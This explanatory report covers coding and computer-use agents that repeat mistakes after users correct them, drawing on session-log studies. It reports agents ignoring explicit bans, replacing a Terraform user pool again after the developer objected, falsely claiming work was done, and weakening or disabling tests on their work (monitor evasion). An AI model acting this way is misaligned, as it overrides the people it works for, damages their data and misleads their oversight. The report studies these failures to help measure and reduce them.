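# Coding and computer-use agents repeating mistakes users already corrected

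## How coding and computer-use agents receive a correction

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, so it can change a program at a user's request. A computer-use agent receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two of the most popular agents, began as coding tools and can now also operate a desktop.

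Coding and computer-use agents often repeat a mistake after the user has corrected it. For example, a user asks an agent to leave the test files as they are, the agent agrees, and twenty steps later it edits one. A correction is any message or action by which a user marks something as wrong or asks for it to go differently from now on. The agent usually receives it as a short piece of text near the end of a much longer one.

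### The agent loop

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the rest of the software, which builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and records what happened. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest of the eleven harnesses whose source code the paper examines, has roughly 100 lines of code, with a loop, a single tool (the command line) and a list of messages that only grows. Claude Code has 43 tools and a permission system, but it is built around the same kind of loop.

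Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for Codex. Most other popular agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is the text (and sometimes images) that the model can read when it produces its next output. It contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's instruction files and the conversation so far.
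2. The model writes either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command.
3. The harness runs the tool. Until it does, nothing on the disk changes.
4. The harness appends the request and its result to the transcript, the running record of the session, and goes back to the first step. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call in it.

In a worked example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent does this in four passes: it runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source and test files, edits the source and reruns the tests, then reports success. A complex job can take dozens of tool calls in sequence. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to the final reply one turn, but Anthropic's developer documentation calls each pass a turn, so counts of "turns" from different sources are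 not always comparable.

No step in this loop trains the model. Its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what it writes, stay the same throughout a session while its input grows. As of January 2026, according to Bolin, the Codex harness sent the whole history again with every request rather than relying on the server to keep it. A correction can therefore affect what the agent does only as text in the context, which the model may or may not follow, or as a rule the harness enforces, for instance by refusing to run a command whatever the model writes.

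Bolin's example of a follow-up message is a correction. Codex has added an architecture diagram to a project, and the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The harness appends this reply to the list, labels it as a user message and sends the whole list again. OpenAI's interface ranks messages by role, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. The correction should therefore take priority over the model's earlier output but not over the developer's instructions.

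Codex starts each new input with the old one unchanged, so that the servers can reuse computation they have already done. Even when a setting changes, it tends to add a new message rather than edit an old one. A mistake therefore stays in the context along with its correction, and a rejected block of code usually takes up far more room than the sentence rejecting it.

### When the transcript outgrows the model

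Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context limit, or context window, is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit as 1,000,000 for Claude Fable 5 and describes what happens when a session approaches it. The harness performs compaction, replacing the long transcript with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary, and the work continues from there. All five harnesses in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) have a component for compaction.

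The full record usually stays in storage, but summarizing it again for each new message would be too expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Fable 5 to reduce an 800,000-token history to 100,000 tokens costs $8 for the reading and $5 for the writing, and that the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. Agents instead carry the summary forward, and the next compaction summarizes that summary. If the first summary omits a correction, the model no longer has it unless the user repeats it or the agent looks it up in the stored record. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns users that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way.

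### What the model can read of each correction

Users are most likely to explain a correction when they type it as a message. In Claude Code, they can send one before the agent's turn ends, and the model receives it as soon as the running tool calls finish, before its next step.

The meaning of a typed correction may depend on the context in which the user wrote it. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays recorded sessions with new agents, and a complaint that the agent committed code too early makes no sense if the new agent has not committed anything. The system therefore reconstructs from the recording what the user wanted, the criteria for accepting the work and the conditions under which the user would raise each point. An agent that has to apply "not yet" or "not like that" forty steps later needs much the same information, and it usually has to work it out from the surrounding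 transcript alone.

An interruption stops the agent without explaining what it did wrong. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for an instruction. If the user then types only "continue", the model has little information about what to change.

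When a user rejects a command that the agent has proposed, the harness does not run it, and the model receives a rejection message instead of the command's output. In Anthropic's sample code, the message is "User denied this action", whether the user meant "never run this", "not now" or "wrong folder". According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The different approach may still do what the user did not want.

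The permission prompt also lets a user make an approval permanent but not a refusal, at least in the example Anthropic shows for a test command. The options there are "yes", "yes" without asking again for that kind of command, "yes" with a switch to "auto mode", and "no". Refusals by users are likely to become rarer because recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user.

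A user may fix the code by hand without telling the agent. If the model has already read the file, Claude Code adds a note about the change to the context. The note can't include the user's unstated reason for the edit, so it doesn't distinguish a bug fix from a change of taste.

Undoing an edit can leave it in the model's context. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rewind menu can restore the files, the conversation or both. If the user restores only the files, the conversation still contains the rejected edit and often the agent's statement that the job is done. Anthropic's rewind function for developers also restores only the files. Restoring both removes the mistake from the context, along with every correction the user typed after the restore point. The menu puts the original prompt back in the input box, but resending it unchanged gives the model no new information. Rewinding also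 generally doesn't undo changes the agent made through shell commands, so part of the mistake may remain on disk.

When an agent works on a screen, the user can also take control of the mouse. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes taking over, which gives the user direct control of the environment, from interrupting, which pauses or stops the agent. Codex users can do either at any time, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) stepped in when an agent chose a location filter too early, kept repeating an invalid action, or overlooked a requirement such as shoes under $100. Some took over preemptively, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors.

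After a user takes control and hands it back, the model mainly gets the state of the screen. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a browser agent, since withdrawn, that captured no screenshots while the user had control. The purpose was to protect passwords, but the missing screenshots would also hide how a user corrected something. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) notes that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, asked users, before it resumed, to record the changes they had made. This request suggests that the designers did not expect the screen alone to convey a correction.

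Corrections are even harder to detect when the agent works on the user's own desktop. *OpenGCUA* (2026) points out that the user may keep working while the agent runs, and that unrelated applications can change the screen while the model is still reasoning, so a corrective click can look like any other change. A small manual fix to a settings panel may also be illegible to the model, because Claude Code shrinks the image of the screen before the model receives it. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* gives the example of a laptop screen of 3456 by 2234 pixels, which is reduced to roughly 1372 by 887.

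### Where a correction can be kept

How long a correction lasts depends on where it ends up.

| Place | How it acts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The model can read the user's exact words on each call | Until compaction, a rewind past that point or the start of a new session |
| Summary | The model can read whatever the summary kept | Until the next compaction, which may drop more |
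| Instruction file | The harness loads it into the context as standing guidance | Across sessions, until someone edits the file |
| Test | A failure puts the mistake back in the context as tool output | As long as the test stays in the project and someone or something runs it |
| Blocking rule | The harness refuses the action, whatever the model writes | Until someone removes the rule |

The transcript, the summary and the instruction file are all text the model reads, and moving a correction between them changes how long it lasts more than how strongly it affects the model. The harness delivers Claude Code's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic calls its contents "context, not enforced configuration". A correction lasts longer in the file. After a compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, although it does not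 automatically reread CLAUDE.md files in subfolders. A user who closes the program and later resumes the session gets its context back, but a new session starts without the conversation.

A blocking rule acts outside the model. It may be a setting that denies a particular command, or a hook, which is a small script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. A blocking rule works only when a program can recognize the violation, as with "never push to the main branch" but not "stop overcomplicating this." A test is weaker because it does not prevent the mistake, but it produces evidence the model can read. In an example from UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, the harness runs a test suite and adds the result, two failed and 14 passed, to the model's context.

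A correction can also be in the transcript but missing from the context of the agent doing the work. Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. Anthropic says that a subagent starts fresh unless it is a "fork", which begins with a copy of the conversation. If the user made a correction only in the main chat, a fresh subagent receives it only if the main agent passes it on. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent delegated at least one task in 48% of Claude Code sessions.

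### How long a correction now has to hold

Agents can now stay on one task for hours or longer. Codex can work autonomously for weeks, according to *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen*, The Decoder's report on a 2026 update. Everyday runs are shorter, and in Baumann and colleagues' data even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasts just under an hour. They also cite reports that agents succeed on half of the coding tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the 12 hours is the person's working time, not the agent's running time.

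SWE-chat contains more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session. If a user corrects the agent a third of the way through such a session, more than 70 tool calls remain. Not all of them give the agent a chance to repeat the mistake, but the risk of a repeat rises quickly with the number that do. If an agent follows a rule 99% of the time, and each occasion is independent of the others (an unrealistic assumption), its chance of getting through 100 occasions without a lapse is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

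## What counts as repeating a corrected mistake

An agent repeats a corrected mistake when four conditions hold at the same moment:

1. The user has corrected something the agent did.
2. The correction covers the present occasion.
3. The user has not withdrawn or replaced the correction.
4. The agent does the corrected thing again.

A repeated mistake counts even if the user doesn't notice it, as when an agent puts back a function the user told it to delete and nobody opens the file for a month. Studies of session logs need a narrower test because they mostly find what users complained about. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 recorded sessions and counted a failure only if the developer's later messages revealed it, which leaves out failures that developers fixed without mentioning them.

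The categories in these studies also mix repeats with other failures. The largest category in Tang and colleagues' data, violation of a developer's constraint, includes both first and repeated violations of a rule. *Wink* (2026), a paper on misbehaving coding agents, groups ignored feedback with excessive editing and overlong explanations.

### A worked example: npm and pnpm

npm and pnpm are two programs that download the packages a JavaScript project depends on. They keep separate records of the versions they install, so a project that mixes them can end up with different versions on different machines. In this invented session the project uses pnpm. Each user message and each agent step counts as one turn.

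| Turn | What happens | User has corrected it? | Correction covers this turn? | Still in force? | Agent does it again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Agent runs `npm install` | No | No | No | No |
| 6 | User writes "Use pnpm in this project, never npm" | Yes | No agent action to cover | Yes | No |
| 7 | Agent runs `pnpm install` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8–21 | Agent reads and edits source files | Yes | No | Yes | No |
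| 22 | Agent adds a package with `pnpm add` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 23–39 | Agent reads and edits source files | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 40 | Agent runs `npm install` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only turn 40 meets all four conditions. Turn 5 is an ordinary mistake, since the user had not yet objected to anything. The long stretches of editing don't show whether the agent was following the correction, because it had no packages to install during them. The agent had three occasions to follow the correction and failed on one, so its failure rate is one in three rather than one in 34.

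If the user had written at turn 30 that npm was fine in the documentation folder, and the agent had run the command there, it would not have been a repeat. If the agent had used Yarn, a third package manager, at turn 40, it would still have repeated the mistake of installing packages with something other than pnpm, even though it had not gone back to npm.

### Later lapse and failed uptake

The breach at turn 40 is a later lapse, meaning the agent followed the correction at least once and then broke it. If the agent had responded to turn 6 with another `npm install` and kept using npm, that would be failed uptake, meaning it never followed the correction, even if it said "understood".

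The distinction changes where to look for the cause. In the npm session, two correct installs suggest that the model received the correction and could act on it, so the next thing to check is what changed between turns 22 and 40. The harness may have compacted the transcript, a lot of newer text may have accumulated after the correction, or a subagent that never received the correction may have run the command.

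When an agent fails to take up a correction, it makes sense to check first whether the correction reached it. A post on Google's AI developer forum, titled *Diff comments seem to be frequently lost and ignored*, describes this problem. The user had attached a correction to one line of a diff, which is a line-by-line display of a proposed change. If the harness drops a comment like this, rewording it will not help.

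An agent can also receive a correction and still not follow it. In *Agent mode going off the deep end*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user asked an agent to add a prefix to certain class names in a file and change nothing else. The agent changed other attributes, and did so again after the user restated the limit in capitals. The user typed these corrections into the chat, so a delivery failure is unlikely. The model was old, but this is a clear case of failed uptake.

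A session in the appendix of the SWE-chat paper also counts as repeating a corrected mistake. Baumann and colleagues present it as an example of low success, with a score of 10 out of 100. The agent kept changing the wrong animation parameter after the user had corrected it, while still attempting the same job. Nothing in the paper's description suggests that the user withdrew the corrections or that the agent followed them. Baumann and colleagues add that the agent failed to verify its assumptions before editing. This suggests that the agent was wrong about what the parameter controlled, not that it forgot the corrections, so a quick test of which parameter moved the animation would probably have helped more than a reminder.

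The distinction suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. An agent may use pnpm at turn 7 because it found pnpm's version record on the disk, rather than because of anything the user said. A lapse can also happen without any change in the session. Suppose an agent had an independent 10% chance of breaking the rule at each install. It would produce the sequence in the npm session, two correct installs and then a breach, about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), and would break the rule at the first install 10% of the time.

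It is hard to tell from a log why an agent made a mistake. Two researchers working with Tang and colleagues labeled the same 100 episodes and agreed on what had gone wrong in 79% of them, but on why in only 65%. It is therefore safer to classify a repeat first by what the agent did, and then try to explain it.

### The three main patterns

**Reverting an accepted fix.** The agent brings back something the user had already made it change. Tang and colleagues describe agents that returned to an earlier style of user interface. They classify this as context loss, a failure to carry earlier decisions forward. It can happen as a side effect of unrelated work, for instance when an agent rewrites a whole file from an old copy in its context. The user may then have no reason to check the part that changed back.

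An agent can repeat a corrected mistake by **retrying a rejected approach**, even if the code is new. In *Why does Codex repeat the same mistakes?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer says they told Codex more than 20 times not to build fixed reply templates into a project where a model was supposed to write all replies to users. Codex often acknowledged the rule, then brought the templates back as "fallback handling" or "guard blocks". This is one frustrated user's account, and the thread doesn't include the code, but it illustrates why a search for the same text or command would miss many repeats of this kind.

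**Running a banned command again.** The npm session is the simplest form. The nearest real case in Tang and colleagues' examples involves Terraform, a tool that changes cloud infrastructure according to configuration files. A developer wanted to enable passwordless login, and the agent's changes replaced the "user pool" that holds the accounts. The developer angrily objected that this had destroyed user data. Two turns later, the developer reported an error showing that the agent's changes would have deleted the pool again, and the agent admitted it. The developer had never typed "do not replace the user pool", but the objection after the first loss had made that instruction clear. This is failed uptake because the agent shows no sign of having complied in between.

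### Failures that look similar

If CLAUDE.md contains the rule "use pnpm" and the agent runs npm for the first time, it has violated a standing rule but has not repeated a corrected mistake. A first departure from a request is not a repeat either. In another of Baumann and colleagues' examples, a user asked for an update to a README file, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and resent the request word for word. The agent would be repeating a corrected mistake only if it ran installation commands again after that.

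A new bug of the same kind is harder to separate from a repeated mistake. Suppose a user points out that a function crashes on an empty list, the agent fixes it, and an hour later it writes another function that crashes the same way. The second crash is a repeat if the user had written "always handle empty lists", but a new bug if the user had only reported the first crash. Similarly, a user may report that a feature is still broken, or broken again, after the agent has tried to fix it. An agent that tries a different fix each time isn't doing the same thing again, even though the symptom is the same.

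Sometimes the user has changed their mind. Baumann and colleagues call such users "mind changers" and give the example of one who first wanted to hide a command in a program and then decided to remove it. The agent did not make a mistake when it hid the command. If the user later tells the agent to keep the command hidden after all, an agent that hides it again is following the user's latest instruction.

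Agents also repeat errors that only a tool has reported. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents' runs, found that 82% of failed runs continued after an error had made success impossible, some by repeating the same unsuccessful strategy. Replying to *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly*, a report about one of its models, Cursor attributed the loop to the model failing to detect that its edits were already in place. No user had corrected the agent in either case. Detecting a loop also differs from detecting a later lapse. One warning sign in *Wink* is three or more similar tool calls in a row, which would not flag the npm session, where the agent makes only one bad call after the correction.

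A tool error becomes a correction once the user passes it on as a complaint. In one of Tang and colleagues' sessions, an agent joined two commands with `&&`, which the user's version of the PowerShell command line did not accept. The user pasted in the error message, and the agent ran the commands separately. Using `&&` again thirty turns later would have been a later lapse. Another user in the Codex thread saw the agent repeatedly fail to run commands for NuGet, a package manager, because it ran them without the permission they needed. The user added the solution to AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file, and reported that the agent never made the mistake again. The failures before that note were only repeated tool errors, but another one after it would have met all four conditions.

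### Hard cases

The scope of a correction can be unclear. A mock replaces part of a program during a test. A user who writes "don't mock this" about a test of the payment code may mean one function, the whole payment service or every test in the project. *SWE-WhatIf* includes a useful way to make scope explicit, which is to have a model rewrite each action that drew pushback as an instruction that begins with "Whenever" and names a situation and an act. Here the narrow reading might be "Whenever a test calls the payment service, use the real service", and the broad one "Whenever you write a test, avoid mocks".

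If the agent later mocks the payment service, that is a repeat, because it breaks the rule on both readings. If it mocks the system clock, it breaks only the broad rule, and the case should be marked as unclear. If the user then objects, the broad rule applies from that point on, but the earlier mock still doesn't count as a repeat. The prompt in *SWE-WhatIf* also requires each sentence to work unchanged for an agent on a different task in a different repository. That is too strict here, because "leave config.yaml alone" is a valid correction even if it applies to only one project.

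When two corrections conflict, the agent should normally follow the later one. For example, a user might ask for functions of no more than 30 lines, and later tell the agent to stop splitting everything into small helper functions. A 50-line function written after that repeats a corrected mistake only if the agent could have shortened it without adding helpers, such as by deleting 20 lines of dead code.

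This rule has limits. For example, a user who says "just get it working" hasn't lifted an earlier ban on touching the production database. When an agent can't tell which correction the user cares about more, it should ask. However, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

**A ban still applies when it blocks the task.** Suppose the project's release script calls npm, and the user in the npm session asks for a release. The user has not withdrawn the ban, so an agent that runs the script repeats the mistake. It should stop and explain the problem. Just writing "release it" doesn't make an exception to the ban, though asking for the script by name does if the user knows what it does.

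An agent that ignores a ban because it thinks the user cares more about the release than the package manager can justify ignoring any ban that gets in its way. With npm, it may well be right about the user's priorities, but some bans protect things that are hard to replace. Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes with hard-to-reverse damage, and in most of them the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorized to do.

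**A merge can undo a fix.** A merge combines two lines of work on the same project, and it often loses a fix when someone resolves a conflict between the two versions by keeping the wrong one. This counts as repeating a corrected mistake if the agent made that choice, but not if a colleague did, even though the old bug returns either way.

An agent can bring back a corrected bug by running a merge that finishes without a conflict, for instance because the other branch contains a second copy of the faulty code in a new file. This case is awkward to classify because the agent's command brought the bug back, but the agent neither wrote nor chose the code. It is better classed as a regression, the general term for a fault that returns after a fix. If the user points it out and the agent then runs the same merge again, the second merge counts as a repeat.

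## How often corrected mistakes return in real coding sessions

There appears to be no published figure for how often a coding agent repeats a mistake after its user has corrected it. In the largest relevant study, Tang and colleagues found 16,118 failures that drew complaints from developers in 20,574 real sessions. Broken rules were the most common kind of failure. They didn't separate first complaints from complaints about mistakes the developer had already corrected, but a few other measurements come closer to a repeat rate for particular kinds of mistake.

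### How Tang and colleagues counted failures

The sessions come from 1,639 code repositories and two kinds of public log. Some developers had used a tool called SpecStory to save their chats with coding agents as project files, then published those files with their code. Others had opted in to the public logging behind SWE-chat. The sessions cover agents built into code editors, such as Cursor, and command-line agents, such as Claude Code.

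GPT-5.4 read the sessions in three passes. In the first, it looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant and the developer visibly pushed back. It had to support each episode with a quotation and leave out doubtful ones. In the second, it checked each episode against the quotations and discarded the unsupported ones. In the third, it labeled what went wrong, why, what the consequences were and how the episode ended.

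The second pass kept about 56% of the candidates. When Tang and colleagues loosened its instructions, it kept 74%, but 27 of the 30 newly admitted episodes they read were false positives. More than a third of the discarded candidates were claims that the agent had failed to do something, when it might have done it through tool calls missing from the log. Much of the evidence is therefore what the agent and the developer wrote to each other, rather than a record of what the agent ran.

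Human experts who checked samples of the results judged 93% of the episodes genuine and 82% of the labels correct, but only 72% of the cause labels. Tang and colleagues also reran all three passes on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which found 362 valid episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340, and sorted them similarly. The overall shares are therefore probably sound, but the breakdown by cause is less reliable.

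### Broken rules and their causes

The label "developer constraint violation" applies to 38.33% of the episodes, or about 6,200. It covers any explicit developer instruction that the agent didn't follow, including prohibitions, required steps and rules the developer had already restated. The share was 49.49% on the command line and 32.26% in editors. Faulty code was less common on the command line (8.49%) than in editors (22.89%). The two groups used different agents for different work, so these differences don't show that using the command line makes an agent worse at following rules.

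Some of these violations are certainly repeats. Tang and colleagues describe agents that broke a rule again after repeated pushback. The Terraform session has this label, but first violations have it too.

The cause labels look more promising, because one of them is about losing track of earlier decisions.

| Cause label | When it applies | All episodes | Editors | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
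| Instruction-following failure | The agent broke a clear instruction and nothing in the log explains why | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Cannot determine | The log doesn't reveal the cause | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| Underspecified instruction | The request was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Premature action | The agent acted before checking the state of the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
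| Scope overreach | The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
| Context loss | The agent contradicted something settled earlier in the conversation | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| Default-driven override | The agent followed its usual practice over a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because about 6% of episodes have two causes.

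The 4.30% for context loss is an unreliable measure of how many failures were repeats, because the label covers some failures that may not be repeats and leaves out some that clearly are. It includes an agent that deletes a file the developer had asked it to keep, which may be its first mistake of the session. The paper labels the cause of the Terraform episode as instruction-following failure, even though its title for the episode begins with the word "Repeated".

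Instruction-following failure, the largest category, covers cases where the agent ignored a clear instruction and none of the more specific explanations fits. It could include an agent that lost the correction in a compaction that wasn't visible in the log, as well as one that had the correction in its context and didn't act on it. Tang and colleagues report direct evidence in the log for 94.18% of these labels, but that evidence shows that the agent disobeyed a clear instruction and doesn't show why it did so.

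The 2.44% figure for default-driven override is also questionable. The label is for cases where the agent follows its habits despite a preference the developer has stated. The paper applies it to the PowerShell session, where habit may well explain the agent's use of `&&` but didn't override a correction, because the developer had not yet objected to the syntax.

### How the failures ended

In 90.50% of episodes, the failure wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no damage to the project or anything outside it. In another 8.44%, it caused damage that was easy to reverse. These figures describe single episodes, so they don't measure the burden of dealing with the same failure five times.

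Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) show any resolution within the conversation. The agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49% of these and without pushback in 2.99%, and the developer took over in the remaining 5.52%. Mistakes that an agent fixes before the developer objects will mostly be missing from the data, so the 2.99% figure isn't good evidence that agents rarely correct themselves.

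The outcome of the other 90.67% of episodes is unknown. A developer who moves on to the next request may have a working fix or may have given up. Developers report failures far more often than they confirm successes. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with several of the same authors, classified 74,998 messages that developers sent to agents in code editors and found that 24.00% reported a failure and 2.65% confirmed that something had worked.

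Even a visible resolution doesn't mean the fix lasted. In the invented npm session, the agent switches to pnpm right after the correction, which would count as a resolution. The lapse at turn 40 would be recorded only if the user complained about it, and then as a new episode.

### From one session to the next, and over time

Failures cluster in particular repositories. After a session with at least one failure, the probability of a failure in the next session was 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without one. If the share of sessions with a failure was stable, these figures imply that it was roughly 41%.

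One explanation is that the agent loses the user's corrections when a new session starts. But neighboring sessions also tend to share a developer, a codebase and an agent. A developer who complains readily, or a project with an awkward build system, would produce the same pattern even if the agent followed every correction.

The type of failure tends to persist as well. In pairs of neighboring sessions that both contained failures, Tang and colleagues found that if the first had an operational error, such as a malformed command or a wrong path, the second was about four times as likely as usual to have one. For faulty code, the ratio was 1.61. The high ratio for operational errors fits problems like the NuGet commands that kept failing until a user put the solution in AGENTS.md. However, a malformed command in the second session may be different from the one in the first.

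Failures per 100 user messages fell by about 0.8 a month from February 2025 to April 2026, based on a fitted line. Better models are a likely reason, but the mix of sessions also changed. Command-line sessions, where one message often sets off much more work, became more common later in the period. They had 5.1 failures per 100 user messages, compared with 13.2 in editor sessions, so this shift lowers the average even if no agent improves.

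Constraint violations made up a growing share of failures over the same period, both overall and within editor and command-line sessions separately. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which a test can check, more reliably than it rewards following a developer's particular rules. That is plausible, though their data can't test it. The share of violations can also grow while agents break rules less often. For example, if failures fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share of violations rose from 30% to 45%, violations would fall from 3 to 2.25 per 100 messages.

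### Why the episodes don't give a recurrence rate

Tang and colleagues' data cannot be used to calculate a recurrence rate, such as the one in three in the npm session, because they include neither how many times an agent repeated a corrected mistake nor how many times the correction applied.

The breaches are hard to count because one episode can include several. The first-pass instructions call for separate episodes when the rule, the defect or the developer's corrective action differs, so three breaches of the same rule could count as one episode or three, depending on how the developer responded. The Terraform session, with its two rounds of damage or near-damage, counts as one. The pipeline also cut long transcripts before the model read them. When Tang and colleagues reran 30 sessions uncut, 81.8% of the episodes found in either version appeared in both. Some of that difference may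 be chance, but cutting transcripts is a particular problem for detecting later lapses because the correction and the breach can be far apart.

The occasions when a correction applies are even harder to count. An agent that follows a correction nine times and breaks it once produces at most one episode, and so does an agent that breaks it at the first opportunity.

Searches for user pushback miss repeated mistakes that draw no complaint. In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Meiklejohn (2026), a developer who built a concert app with Claude, describes a function that was supposed to mark shows as live when they started. The agent removed a date-handling fix within twelve hours after it was added. The next repair left the function broken in a different way. It failed every minute until Meiklejohn noticed that no show had gone live automatically for two days, and a search for pushback would find nothing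 in that period.

False reports of success make this worse, because a user who believes one has no reason to object again. Such reports appear in 22.58% of Tang and colleagues' episodes. In 27.56% of those, or about 6% of all episodes, the agent had also broken a rule, typically while reporting that it had met the developer's condition. These are only the cases that the developer caught. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a user describes telling an agent to remove every regular expression (a pattern for matching text) from a program. The agent left some in and reported that they were all gone.

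The people in the data aren't typical either. They chose to publish their sessions, and Tang and colleagues expect early adopters to be overrepresented. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user in SWE-chat was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. Less careful users would probably complain less about the same number of mistakes.

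Tang and colleagues' replication package contains every label and the details of every session, but no label marks a failure as a repeat of an earlier one. Two constraint violations in the same session might concern the same rule or two unrelated ones. For projects with permissive licenses, the package also includes descriptions and quotations, so a researcher could read those episodes in order and count the rules that developers had to enforce twice. This would give a minimum number of repeats. Calculating a rate would also require the full sessions, with their tool calls, to find when the agent complied.

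### Measurements that come closer

In *Programming by Chat*, 3.76% of developers' messages told the agent that its last fix hadn't worked. The share was 4.21% in sessions with at least four messages and 1.06% in shorter ones. These messages made up about one in six of those that reported a failure. Another 7.21% of all messages redirected an agent whose output ran but wasn't what the developer wanted. GPT-5 mini labeled the messages, and its labels matched human judgments fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.80 out of 1.

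Messages like these can come in long runs. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) examines one developer's complete prompt log, which includes nine messages in a row about a list selection that kept disappearing. Seven briefly reported that it still didn't work, one described the conditions under which it failed, and the last reported that it was fixed. The number of messages doesn't show whether the agent tried the same fix seven times or seven different ones.

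A developer's own incident log can show repeats more directly. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Babysitting the Agent*, reports 22 notable failures in one week and 34 in the next. In about half of each week's failures, the agent claimed that something worked and the user found that it didn't. Meiklejohn wrote 52 new guardrails in those two weeks, each in response to an incident. Meiklejohn had to write one of them, against editing a branch whose changes have already been merged, four times because the agent kept making that mistake. This is good evidence that one mistake came back, but the log doesn't record how often the agent could have made it and didn't.

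Data from Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) can be used to put a rough upper limit on blatant repeats of two serious kinds of misconduct. One is overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The other is monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a check on its work without permission, for example by disabling tests. The study covers 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and the research group's own work. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued the other side of every case marked severe.

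Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. The rubric counts a case as severe if the agent keeps overselling after the user caught it and told it off, or keeps bypassing a check after the user repeatedly told it not to. If the judge missed few of these cases, blatant repeats of each kind occurred in no more than about 2% of sessions. Transluce doesn't count these repeats separately, and most of the severe cases may involve other behavior, such as merging unreviewed code.

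That ceiling is a share of all sessions, including those in which the user never objected to either behavior. Repeats could be much more common among sessions where the user did object. The result also depends heavily on which users are included. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules to break. In Transluce's own sessions, the severe rates were 0.0% for monitor evasion and 0.1% for overselling.

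*Wink*, which tests an automatic correction system on coding agents at Meta, comes closest to reporting a recurrence rate. A second model monitors the agent and, when it detects misbehavior, adds a correction, hidden from the user, to the agent's context. A judge model then reads the next 15 steps and counts the agent as recovered if the misbehavior has stopped and the agent is clearly making progress.

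Among 5,194 runs with a single correction, 90.93% recovered. The rate was 87.83% when the agent had ignored the user's instructions or made changes nobody had asked for. The true recovery rate may well be lower, because in a manual check of tens of runs, only 85.71% of those the judge had passed had really recovered. If that held across the whole sample, about 78% of runs would have recovered, plus any that the judge had wrongly failed.

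Looking only at runs with one correction also favors the agent, because a mistake that quickly came back could trigger a second correction and exclude the run. About half of the 10,554 runs in the experiment had more than one correction. Around 80% of those recovered, though the later corrections may have been for different problems.

A model writes these corrections as explicit lists of what to do and what to avoid, which is often more than an agent gets from a user's "still broken". The 15-step test is also short. In the npm session, the agent lapsed 34 turns after the correction, so *Wink*'s judge would have counted that agent as recovered.

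## Corrections lost when the agent summarizes its context

An agent can follow a correction for hours and then repeat the mistake because compaction removed the correction from its context. A correction the user typed into the chat stays in context only if the model included it in the summary or the harness kept the original message.

### How compaction works

Compaction has four steps:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the context and acts once they pass a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90–95% of the context limit.
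2. The harness adds a request for a summary to the end of the transcript, and a model writes one. This is usually the same model that has been doing the work.
3. The harness takes the old transcript out of the context and puts the summary in its place, sometimes with a few other items.
4. The agent continues from the new context until that fills up too.

Harnesses differ in what they keep besides the summary. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) keeps the original task instruction and the latest step word for word. OpenCode, the open-source coding harness that Salle and colleagues used, keeps only the system prompt and adds an instruction to carry on.

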